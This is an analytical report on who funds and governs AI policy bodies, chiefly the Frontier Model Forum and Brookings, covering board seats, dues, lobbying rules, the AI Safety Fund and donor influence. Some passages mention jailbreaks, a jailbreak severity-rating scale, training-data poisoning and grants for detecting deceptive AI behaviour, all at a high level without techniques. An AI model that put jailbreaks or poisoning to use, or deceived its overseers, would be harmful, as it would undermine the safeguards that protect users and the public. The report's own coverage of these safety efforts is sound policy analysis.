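# AI industry safety forums and independent think tanks: who sets the policy agenda and who works there

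## The organisations that advise on AI policy

Much of the expert advice that governments receive on artificial intelligence comes from a small group of outside organisations. AI companies fund and oversee some of them. Others are policy institutes, usually called think tanks, funded by foundations, governments, individuals and, often, companies. Both kinds write guidance, answer official consultations and testify before Congress, and some train people who go on to work in government. The field is young, with eight of the twelve bodies in the table below dating from 2016 or later.

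In November 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers set up, published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a short guide to the written policies in which a developer names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards that each one triggers. The guide has no named author. The Forum drew it from commitments that companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, its members' published frameworks and expert input, and presented it as "a preliminary consensus among member firms". By contrast, Brookings, a think tank in Washington, takes no position of its own under its *Research Independence and Integrity Policies*. Every publication carries "the sole conclusions of its authors", and scholars keep the final say over method, analysis and conclusions.

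The need for agreement affects what the Frontier Model Forum publishes. In its guide, the Forum asks developers to plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyber attacks. On increasingly autonomous systems, it wrote only that further risk areas might emerge and that there was not yet broad agreement on what they should be. A scholar writing alone does not have to wait for agreement, but may reach a wrong conclusion that nobody else shares. In the Forum's favour, companies are more likely to act on guidance that their own experts have accepted, and those experts know things about the models that outsiders cannot see.

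US federal oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is largely voluntary, and so is the accord that President Trump and AI company leaders signed in September 2026. Where no federal statute sets the details, a private body's document can become the working standard, so it matters who writes it. The Frontier Model Forum has already offered its members' expertise for voluntary guidelines on AI agents. It made the offer in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security*, sent in March 2026 to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute.

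### Kinds of organisation

An industry body is a non-profit funded and overseen by the companies whose conduct it addresses. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These firms pay its fees, and their representatives make up its board. Staff run workshops with specialists from the firms, draft its publications, and take them through several rounds of review by internal and external experts. The Forum's *Director of Programs* job notice describes this process as the main work of the post. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies met regularly, and their discussions contributed to three papers. One of these, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), describes an "emerging industry consensus" on the point at which a model's biological capabilities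 call for more testing or stronger safeguards.

Two other industry bodies work more on engineering than on policy. MLCommons brings together companies and universities to build shared tests, first of computing speed and later of safety. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose sponsors include Google and Microsoft, produces security guidance and tools within OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Neither needs to lobby to have influence, because a test that everyone uses does much to define what counts as safe.

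In a government-convened consortium, an agency brings together companies, universities and civil society groups to work on a task, but keeps control of the official text. The US AI Safety Institute launched one in February 2024 with more than 200 members. The Frontier Model Forum joined as a founding member, according to its *Publications* list, so its member companies could contribute both directly and through the Forum.

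A think tank is a non-profit that researches public policy and publishes its findings, usually with recommendations. Brookings began in 1916 as the Institute for Government Research, according to Ballotpedia's *Brookings Institution*. It now has an AI initiative linking centres that work on subjects including regulation, education and China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, founded in 1910, began working on AI through its research on international security. RAND grew out of a US Army Air Forces project and became a separate non-profit in 1948; it still runs four research centres for the federal government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded in 2019, is part of Georgetown University.

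The newer institutes are smaller and more specialised. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reported that it published eight major reports in 2025, on topics such as chip smuggling and data centre security (IAPS, 2025). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which started in Silicon Valley in 2014, reported having more than 30 full-time staff after a year of very fast growth (FAI, 2026). The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, studies the social consequences of AI and the power of the companies that build it.

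These think tanks choose their subjects differently. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. A sponsor's choice of question does not determine the answer, and RAND puts its research through a quality assurance process before releasing it. But research on questions that no sponsor wants answered depends on RAND's philanthropic money and its endowment, which it calls modest. Under its *Funding Policy*, CSET combines questions from policymakers with subjects that its own staff propose.

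A company policy institute is a research unit inside an AI company. Its staff may have data that nobody outside can get and real freedom day to day, but the company pays their salaries and can close the unit. A placement fellowship pays someone, often a person with technical training, to work for a fixed term in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs such a programme. Its fellows may end up drafting or reviewing the text that the other organisations hope to influence.

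### Tax status and lobbying

Two categories in the US tax code cover most of these bodies. Section 501(c)(3) is for charities, which must serve the public. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. Section 501(c)(6) is for business leagues, which serve a common business interest. Members can usually deduct their dues as a business expense, except the share that pays for lobbying.

By default, a charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its activities, but Congress never set a numerical threshold for "substantial". A charity can instead opt for fixed limits: 20% of the first $500,000 that it spends on its mission in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. For a charity that spends $20 million, the formula gives $1.15 million, so the ceiling limits its lobbying to $1 million, or 5% of its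 spending. Charities may not support or oppose candidates for office. A business league can lobby without limit on matters that concern its members' trade.

Approaches to lobbying in this field do not follow the split between industry bodies and think tanks. The Forum, a business league, has a policy against lobbying. Brookings, a charity, forbids its personnel to lobby. CSET does not advocate for policies, although its papers may include researchers' assessments of actions that would serve US security. AI Now, also a charity, addressed a statement to Congress on a named bill in November 2026, which the rules for charities allow.

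Lobbying has a narrow meaning in tax law. For a charity, it means trying to influence specific legislation, and it excludes non-partisan analysis, testimony that a committee requests in writing and most comments to agencies on their guidance. An organisation that gives up lobbying can therefore still give the government a good deal of advice. The Forum submitted five written comments on federal consultations between September 2024 and March 2026, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, gave evidence to a House subcommittee in June 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) promised to refrain from advocating specific policy measures, then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and to clarify what antitrust law allows companies to share. These are preferences about policy, although he named no bill.

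The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 paper, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, dealt more directly with the design of regulation. It recommended defining the incidents that developers must report narrowly and precisely, with input from those who would have to report them, and warned that broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. Such a duty would probably fall on the Forum's own members. The advice still has a reasonable basis, since the Forum drew on aviation and nuclear energy, and a regulator flooded with trivial reports will miss the serious ones. But an organisation whose members did not expect to face a reporting duty might have given more space to the risk that an overly narrow definition would let companies keep embarrassing failures to themselves.

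### From industry-run to industry-free

The table is ordered roughly by dependence on companies, from the most dependent bodies to AI Now, which takes nothing from them. The government's consortium comes last because it does not fit that scale.

| Body | Founded | Legal form | Main funders | Who settles what a paper concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | 501(c)(6) | Member firms | Forum staff and member-firm experts, by consensus |
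| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | Project of OASIS Open | Sponsor companies | Committees drawn largely from sponsors |
| MLCommons | 2020 | Non-profit membership association | Member organisations | Working groups of members |
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | 501(c)(3) | Companies and foundations | Staff; directors stay out of project findings |
| FAI | 2014 | 501(c)(3) | Foundations, industry, individuals | Named authors |
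| Brookings | 1916 | 501(c)(3) | Foundations, companies, individuals, governments | Named authors |
| CSET | 2019 | Part of Georgetown University | Foundations, with some company money | CSET researchers |
| Carnegie | 1910 | 501(c)(3) | Endowment, foundations, governments | Named authors |
| RAND | 1948 | Non-profit corporation | Government clients, foundations | Researchers, after internal review |
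| IAPS | 2023 | Non-profit | Philanthropic grants and gifts | Named researchers |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | 501(c)(3) | Foundations | AI Now staff |
| US AI Safety Institute consortium | 2024 | Research agreements with a federal agency | Federal government; members lend expertise | The agency |

Most of these organisations fall somewhere between "industry" and "independent". Even Brookings, which has strict rules on authorship, took six-figure sums from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the year to June 2025, according to its *Honor Roll* (2026).

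The AI Now Institute has operated as an independent organisation since mid-2022 and accepts no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it studies. Foundations fund its work, generally without tying grants to specific projects, and the institute does not let them dictate its research areas or influence its findings. Refusing corporate money removes one source of pressure but leaves an institute dependent on foundations that share its interests. It also does not guarantee neutrality, which AI Now does not claim to have. The institute's declared aim is to turn AI away from "unbridled commercial surveillance" and from the concentration of power in a few companies.

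Partnership on AI falls roughly midway between the industry forums and the independent think tanks. Technology companies, civil society groups and academics founded it, with early multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and its DeepMind laboratory, IBM and Microsoft. Companies still provided 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its partners include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but also the American Civil Liberties Union, Carnegie and AI Now, which refuses companies' money.

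Partnership on AI has three rules that are supposed to keep companies from controlling its work. Its *Transparency and Governance* treats primary corporate funding as general support, so a company cannot use that money to buy a particular project. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. The directors approve the overall research and strategic framework but do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects.

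The rules protect a report's conclusions from company influence better than they protect the choice of topics. A director from Apple or Microsoft cannot rewrite a report, but company directors hold half the seats on the board that approves the research framework, and in 2025 the chair was Apple's director of AI research. General support comes without conditions, but donors are not obliged to renew it, so a body that gets half its income from companies has to consider whether they will give again. More philanthropic money would ease that pressure, and in May 2026 Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a collaborative fund.

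According to FAI's preliminary figures for 2025, 56% of its funding came from foundations and non-profits, 31% from industry and venture capital, and 13% from individuals. Revenue reached about $20 million, four times the 2024 figure, so the industry and venture capital share would come to roughly $6 million. Some of the foundation money also has ties to industry, because the donors that FAI lists as philanthropic foundations include the Ethereum Foundation and the Filecoin Foundation, each of which exists to support a particular blockchain technology. Several frontier AI companies helped sponsor FAI's 2025 gala. FAI openly judges itself by whether its reforms last across administrations.

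CSET takes money from both philanthropy and the technology industry. Its largest donor by far is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, but CSET's *Funding Policy* also lists Google.org, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. The $200,000 to $499,999 band includes the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI financed together with several philanthropists.

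## How the Frontier Model Forum is run and paid for

The Frontier Model Forum, which now manages the AI Safety Fund, is small even though its backers are very large companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023 and hired Chris Meserole from Brookings to run it that October. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The Forum took in $3 million in its 2025 financial year, less than a sixth of what FAI raised in 2025.

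### Members and directors

To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a member's models can be considerably less capable than the leading ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must also acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks, publish its guidelines for managing them, and have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release. It must support outside safety research and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

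The criteria require a company to accept publicly that its products could be dangerous, which some developers might refuse to do. They include no procedure for removing a member that later stops meeting them. The same six firms were still the only members when Meserole testified to Congress in June 2026.

In its annual report for 2024-2025, the Frontier Model Forum named one director from each firm:

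| Member firm | Director | Job at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
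| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six board members have titles in policy or external affairs, and Crampton is in charge of responsible AI at Microsoft. Foster does not have a policy title. None of them represents a university, a civil society group or the public.

Each voting member can appoint one director, according to the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces. The company directors were unpaid and gave the Forum about an hour a week each, which is enough time to set priorities and approve budgets but hardly enough to edit papers line by line. The return lists four of the five voting directors as independent, which on this form broadly means that the organisation does not pay them or do business with them, so an executive of a member firm can qualify. The fifth was presumably Meserole, who draws a salary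 from the Forum.

The return recorded a conflict-of-interest policy but no whistleblower policy or independent audit. This is not surprising, because the organisation made its first hire after Meserole only in March 2024, and later returns may differ.

The founders planned to bring in outsiders. In a launch statement that Anthropic published in July 2023, they promised an advisory board "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months. The Forum repeated the promise that October, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023). In September 2024 it was still planning a global advisory board with members from academia and civil society, according to its *Our mission* page. By September 2026 the Forum had removed the plan from that page, and its annual report lists no such board. Either the Forum never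 formed the board or it has not disclosed it.

The Forum consults outside experts on individual papers, as it did on biosafety. But an expert who comes to a workshop on biological thresholds has no obvious way to object that the Forum should be working on something else. An advisory board with a say in strategy could have raised that objection.

### What the members pay

The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. In 2024 it put 55% of its spending into programmes, 42% into administration and 3% into development. The split for 2025 was 61%, 35% and 4%. One would expect the share for administration to fall, because a new organisation has to pay for lawyers, accounts and a website before it can do much else.

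The annual report doesn't give total spending, so nobody can convert these percentages into dollars. Revenue is a poor substitute because the Forum can spend much less than it collects. In the year to June 2024, it collected $2 million in dues and spent only $1,026,420, including $288,172 on its director's pay, $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising. This is probably the year labelled 2024 in the annual report, since the revenue matches, although the Forum labelled it 2023 on its tax return.

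The Forum does not publish what each firm pays. The totals would fit an equal fee of $500,000, which would have raised $2 million from four founders and $3 million from six members. The Forum was also owed exactly $500,000 in unpaid bills at the end of June 2024. But it has not confirmed an equal fee, and other divisions would produce the same totals. The division affects the Forum's independence from any single member. Losing one of six equal payers would cost it a sixth of its income, but it would find it much harder to ignore the displeasure of a company that paid half.

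The three-year commitment gives the staff some protection, because a firm that dislikes a paper cannot stop paying the next month. If the term runs from the date of joining, Amazon and Meta are committed until May 2027, while the founders' first term has already ended. The dues are tiny for companies of this size. Their more valuable contribution is probably the time of their security and biology specialists, which does not appear in the accounts.

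### How a rating scale for jailbreaks came out

The Forum recently published a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Some jailbreaks are of little practical use to an attacker, while others enable serious cyber attacks. Without a common scale, two companies may judge the same technique differently, and a security team may work on a minor flaw while a dangerous one goes unfixed.

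Anthropic, a Forum member, had already been developing its own scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives cyber defenders access to powerful models. It published an early draft when it put its Claude Fable 5 model back on general release. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 3 July 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the scale to help companies and governments discuss the risks. The Forum did not mention this draft when it announced its own framework, so it is unclear how much the framework draws on Anthropic's work.

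Cyber papers need particular care in the Frontier Model Forum's usual workshops and reviews, because a detailed description of an attack can help attackers. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page promises expert review and deliberation before anything is published. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public affairs, credited the jailbreak scale to the Forum's team and "the security experts across member companies who put this together".

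Version 1.0 of the jailbreak rating framework combines scores in four categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Capability gain and capability scope cover what the attacker gains from the jailbreak, while ease of discovery and ease of deployment cover how easily someone could find and use it.

Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied endorsements for the announcement. Three of the five, Larter, Crampton and Baker, sit on the Forum's board, so they were praising an organisation they oversee. Meta supplied no endorsement, possibly because it had reservations or because it missed a deadline.

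Outsiders have until 21 December 2026 to send comments by email. The Forum will consider them "in consultation with our members" and use what it finds relevant in an updated version. It has not promised to publish the comments or explain why it rejects any. It will also keep testing, as it should, whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether the ratings correspond to real differences in risk. Until the results are in, a company that adopts the scale is relying on the judgement of the people who wrote it.

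For now the framework is voluntary, and a company could use it only to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It would matter much more if a regulator required developers to report every jailbreak above a certain rating, because the members would then have helped decide which of their own failures the public hears about.

The firms can reach agreement quickly. As late as November 2024 the Forum had found no consensus on the risks from autonomous systems. By March 2025 its members had included model autonomy among the examples in their information-sharing agreement, and a month later the Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covered some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour. That technical report describes practice across the field rather than any one organisation's methods. This probably makes it easier for six competitors to contribute, but readers cannot tell which of them is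 behind the others.

### Sharing findings between competitors

In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to exchange information about risks specific to frontier AI. It is voluntary, and all six are parties to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as a new jailbreak or a way of poisoning its training data.
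- Threats concern attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them without permission, including who is behind an attack and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or offensive hacking.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so an early warning allows the second company to fix the problem before criminals find it. Companies can privately share details that a think tank could not responsibly publish, because publishing them would also inform criminals.

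The Forum's mandate was to connect industry, civil society and government, but so far only the firms have signed the arrangement. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes the first year's work as designing and implementing the new sharing function. Many developers have separate voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI.

Competition law limits what the members can discuss. At a House hearing on 4 June 2026, Meserole gave the example of distillation, the practice of training one AI model on another's outputs. According to the hearing transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), the Forum had been conservative even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Meserole asked for clearer antitrust guidance. He had a practical reason,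 since the evidence needed is spread across many companies and no single one can see the whole pattern. Antitrust law also exists for good reason, since companies that meet to discuss threats could end up discussing how to keep out cheaper rivals.

Sharing information with competitors does not make a company accountable. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 paper treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools. A version of the paper on the website of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, describes incident reporting as usually running one way, from industry to an authority, within a set time after the event. The March 2025 agreement creates no such duty. It is useful for a firm to tell its five competitors about a dangerous flaw, but the public may never hear of it.

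### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders announced the $10 million fund in October 2023 (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). It later grew to $12 million. The donors included the four founding firms, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped create Skype.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit separate from the companies, managed the fund at first. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on tests for biological risks, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways of spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. That November the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It plans to spend what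 remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research.

The fund has paid for useful biosecurity tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs and microscope images. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can use it to check whether a model could help someone through difficult laboratory work. Nemesys Insights produced about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help with bacterial weapons, and was holding back the dataset until reviewers had decided whether it was safe to release.

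The change of manager removed a layer of separation between the corporate donors and the grants. Meridian, which used to administer the money, was separate from the companies that contributed it. The Forum now awards the grants itself, and the four corporate donors hold four of the six seats on its board, while the philanthropic donors hold none. In its annual report, the Forum does not say who assessed the applications or whether directors took part.

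This could affect research even if no one rejects a proposal for bad reasons. Many grantees build tests for the donors' models and may need the donors' cooperation to run them. A researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason to choose questions the companies will find helpful and avoid ones they will find embarrassing. Policy institutes are affected too, since CSET has received money from the fund.

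There is little sign so far that the research topics have become easier on the companies. Tests of biological and cyber risk can produce results that are awkward for them, and the second round funded many such tests. The Forum's specialists may also be better than a generalist grantmaker at spotting tests that developers will use. But the announced themes of both rounds are technical, so a study of whether companies keep their safety promises would probably need other funding. Naming the reviewers and keeping donors' employees out of decisions would address much of the concern, with few drawbacks.

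### The no-lobbying policy

The Forum states that it "does not engage in lobbying". US law has two main definitions of lobbying for a business league. The tax code's definition mainly covers legislation. A statement to a legislator counts if it refers to a specific bill or proposal and takes a view on it. Direct attempts to sway the President and certain very senior officials also count. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, which determines who must register as a lobbyist, exempts testimony to a congressional committee and replies to an agency's published request for comments.

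By these definitions, the Forum's statement appears to be accurate. Four of its five comments to federal bodies went to NIST or the AI institute inside it and dealt with technical guidance. The fifth, in March 2025, was closer to politics because it concerned the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but like the others, it responded to a public request. Meserole later told Congress that the Forum had argued in this comment that the government would need sophisticated expertise in testing and evaluation. On its first tax return, the Forum also reported that its in-house lobbying had cost $2,000 or less, which is consistent with spending nothing.

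The House hearing showed that an organisation can ask for a lot while staying within the rules. Meserole had promised not to advocate specific measures, but his written testimony argued that any attempt to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation, meaning industrial-scale distillation that breaks the developer's terms of service. He raised the subject twice more when members asked about Chinese models.

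He had a good security argument. A distilled model can acquire the original's hacking skills without its safeguards, and once someone releases it openly, anyone can use it. But distillation also lets competitors cheaply copy the members' most valuable products. Congress was hearing about both a danger to the public and a commercial problem for the Forum's funders, and much the same remedy would address both.

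Meserole was more restrained in other answers. When a congressman asked whether the United States needed a strategy for trusted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, he declined to answer because the Forum works on safety and security, not model development. When another asked which agency should vet new models, he praised CAISI's expertise without endorsing any bill.

The policy probably restricts the members little, since they can speak for themselves. Google, for example, had its own witness on the same panel. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) described the company's AI security products at some length and, in answer to a question, recommended cybersecurity grants for operators of critical infrastructure. Staying out of legislative fights helps the Forum keep the trust of officials, and its members can still take part.

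### Expertise and the veto

The argument for an industry body rests on what companies know. Their staff see attacks on their models as they happen, test unreleased systems, and know which safeguards fail in practice. University researchers can study a public model, but they cannot see the logs used to detect a coordinated attempt to copy it. Rivals need a trusted go-between to pool this knowledge, and the Forum brings together six of the largest developers. It can also publish a paper in months, while Congress may take years to pass a law.

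Much of the knowledge is also dangerous to publish, such as detailed evidence of how a model helps with a pathogen. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests, with some made public, some shared only with trusted experts, and some kept private. The tiers reflected the member firms' own thinking about what to disclose, and a company can have other reasons for secrecy, such as avoiding embarrassment. When a result is both hazardous and embarrassing, outsiders cannot check why it was kept private.

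Critics mainly object that the firms can block anything that would bind them. The Forum's structure makes this plausible. Each firm appoints a director, its experts help with the drafts, and the finished guidance depends on agreement. A recommendation that would burden one member heavily, such as a long delay before releasing a model, is unlikely to get through unless that member accepts it. Staff who know what a firm will refuse may leave it out of the first draft, so a firm can block a proposal without a formal vote.

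There is no public record of a firm vetoing a paper, and the Forum has not published its board's voting rules. Meta's missing endorsement of the jailbreak scale might suggest that a paper can come out without every member's full support, though nobody outside knows whether Meta disagreed. None of the 24 briefs, technical reports and research updates that the Forum listed by the end of July 2026 has a title that names a member firm or mentions checking whether members follow the Forum's advice. Somebody else has to do that checking, because an association of competitors was never likely to do it.

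At the June hearing, Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, called for government rules with real consequences in place of voluntary pledges. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, welcomed a new executive order on vetting frontier models but objected that taking part was optional, which he said left the country "crossing our fingers" that developers would behave well. Jack Cable, who heads a software security company, disagreed and preferred the voluntary approach, because wide access to strong models lets defenders use them before attackers do.

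The Forum is useful on either view. A regulator with legal powers would still need the companies' technical knowledge, and companies under a voluntary system still benefit from warning one another. The objection is strongest when officials treat a Forum paper as a complete account of what developers could reasonably do. The measures six companies have agreed on are good evidence of what they are willing to do, but the paper will usually omit stricter measures they considered and rejected.

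## What independence means, tested on Brookings

A think tank can give officials advice that no funder had to approve, which an association of competitors cannot do. But a donor who would never edit a report may still decide which reports exist by choosing which ones to fund. Independence is therefore better treated as five separate protections, any of which can fail while the others hold. The table gives a rule that would protect each one and an invented example of a breach.

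| What a funder might influence | A rule that would protect it | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Staff set the research agenda, and money comes as general support | A centre shelves its planned study of cloud-computing monopolies and takes a company's grant to study AI skills |
| Method | Authors alone choose the data, measures and comparisons | A company supplies data on condition that the authors leave out its worst product |
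| Conclusions | Authors have the final say, and funders may correct only facts | A scholar softens a call for mandatory audits after a word from the fundraising office |
| Publication | The institute commits in advance to publish, whatever the result | A finished paper sits on a manager's desk until Congress has voted on the bill it concerns |
| Hiring | Funders have no part in appointments, renewals or dismissals | An institute lets a critic's contract lapse to keep a donor |

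Interference with a study's conclusions is much easier to notice than influence over which subjects get studied, because it leaves drafts, emails and an angry author. There is no such evidence when a study is never proposed. An institute can therefore have an excellent record of protecting its conclusions and still work mainly on subjects that suit its donors. Brookings is a good place to test this because it publishes its rules, its accounts and most of its donors' names.

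### What the rules cover

Brookings' protections are strongest for research methods and conclusions. Scholars have the final say over both, and Brookings takes no institutional positions that a donor could pay to shape. It bans lobbying, forbids its staff to promote any donor's interests, and tells them not to let outsiders predetermine their recommendations.

Brookings reviews the donor and the terms before accepting a gift. It refuses to do proprietary research and promises that its trustees and managers will defend scholars whose findings a funder dislikes. Foreign funders must formally agree to its independence principles. The published guidelines don't require this of American companies, so in their case the protection depends on Brookings choosing its donors well.

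Recent articles suggest that Brookings does protect its scholars' conclusions from donors. In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, called a standards proposal from AI executives "obviously self-serving" and urged governments to make the resulting standards binding. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argued that every frontier model should require a licence and an independent audit. Brookings disclosed Google as a donor under both articles, and Meta under Wheeler's. An October 2026 article by Wheeler, listed on Brookings' *TechTank* blog, called the September accord "not enough" in its title.

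These are fairly easy cases, though. All three are opinion pieces, and a donor would gain little by stopping one. The licensing proposal was also close to what leading developers already accepted. Beier and MacCarthy noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed an audit law in Illinois, and wanted audits to count as approved once a set time had passed. A harder test would be a long study with new evidence against a donor's main business.

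Brookings gives scholars fewer guarantees about publication. It does not say that they control whether or when a paper comes out. A scholar could appeal to the promise of a "final word" on their research, and because Brookings refuses proprietary work, a sponsor cannot own the results and suppress them. But Brookings does not commit to publishing every study it accepts money for. It also has a quality review policy, as any serious publisher should, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a paper had failed review because it was weak or because it was unwelcome.

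Brookings' published policies neither give donors a role in appointments nor exclude them. Cameron Kerry, who writes on AI governance, holds a fellowship named after Ann and Andrew Tisch. Andrew Tisch is a trustee, and the couple's foundation gave between $100,000 and $249,999 in the year to June 2025, according to Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Named posts are common at think tanks and universities, and nothing suggests that the Tisches chose Kerry or his subjects. But Brookings would lose little by adopting a written rule that keeps donors out of appointments.

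The Brookings board is much less closely tied to the AI companies than the Frontier Model Forum's. In December 2025 Brookings had dozens of trustees, many of them from finance, and listed none of them as currently working at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Scholars' own interests

A company can also influence a scholar directly, through consulting fees or shares, without funding the institution. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) addresses this for employees, resident and non-resident affiliates, and contractors. Anyone with a conflict must report it to a vice-president and the general counsel's office, and may not act for Brookings in the matter.

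Employees and resident scholars need written approval before they do paid consulting or lobbying related to their Brookings work, join any outside board, or earn more than $15,000 from a related activity. They must post the relevant activities on their Brookings web pages within 30 days, and normally keep them there for a year after the work ends. Brookings' lawyers can waive the posting requirement in rare cases, for legal, safety or national security reasons. Scholars may not accept gifts worth more than $150 in total from an organisation they deal with, apart from exceptions such as conference travel. Brookings can dismiss people who break the rules.

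The policy is looser on shares, counting ownership of a company as a "material interest" only above 5%. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $50 billion, so a scholar could hold several million dollars of Amazon or Microsoft stock and still be far below the limit. The threshold therefore doesn't help a scholar decide whether to report a shareholding. The general ban on conflicts, which includes apparent ones, might still apply, and Brookings has a separate policy on investment conflicts.

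Some of the stricter rules apply only to organisations that directly fund a scholar's own work. For example, a scholar may not keep a speaking fee from such an organisation. The ban does not seem to cover a company that supports Brookings as a whole, so a scholar could probably keep a fee from one.

Job offers are harder to handle. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) assessed an international scheme under which AI developers voluntarily report how they manage risks. One author, Joshua Meltzer, contributed as a Brookings senior fellow but was working on AI policy at Amazon Web Services by the time the report came out. Brookings disclosed his move and its donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon at the end of the report. This is good practice, and there is no sign that the job affected the findings. But the conflict policy does not mention job negotiations,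 so whether scholars have to report them depends on how they read its general definition of a conflict.

Outside authors fill in a separate form, Brookings' *COI Outside Contributors Form* (2025), which requires them to state whether they have worked as a lobbyist or for a foreign principal in the past year. Brookings gets the full answers, but readers see only what it prints with the article.

### Who chooses the topic

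Brookings scholars control how they answer a research question, but the institution does not promise that they will choose it. Its conflict policy covers people, not the grants the institution accepts, and none of its other published rules determines who picks the subject of a study.

In the year to June 2025, donors restricted $52.7 million, or 67%, of the $78.2 million that Brookings received in contributions, grants and contracts. Accountants count a gift as restricted even if the donor limits only when it can be spent, so the share tied to particular projects is probably somewhat lower. Brookings could not simply refuse restricted gifts, because the restricted funds it released for use that year equaled 57% of its operating expenses.

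A former president of Brookings wrote in The New Republic's *Brookings President* that donations to Brookings had "no strings attached". A donor can still restrict the subject of research without influencing its conclusions. For example, a foundation that pays for a study of AI in schools may have no say in the findings, but Brookings cannot spend the money on a study of AI in policing.

Scholars may not feel donor influence as pressure. An older newspaper article, preserved on News Sniffer, a site that tracks edits to news stories, reported that Brookings had given scholars a bigger role in fundraising and donors a voice in the research agenda. One senior fellow, Jonathan Rauch, recalled his delight when his team found a funder for "just what we wanted to do". Nobody had pushed Rauch into the subject, but the donor influenced which of the scholars' many ideas went ahead.

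Restricted grants have some merit. A donor may spot a neglected problem before the scholars do, and a project grant lets an institute hire specialists it could not otherwise afford. Readers could better judge a donor's influence if each paper stated who first proposed its subject. Brookings already credits specific funders in the reports they fund, so this would take one more sentence.

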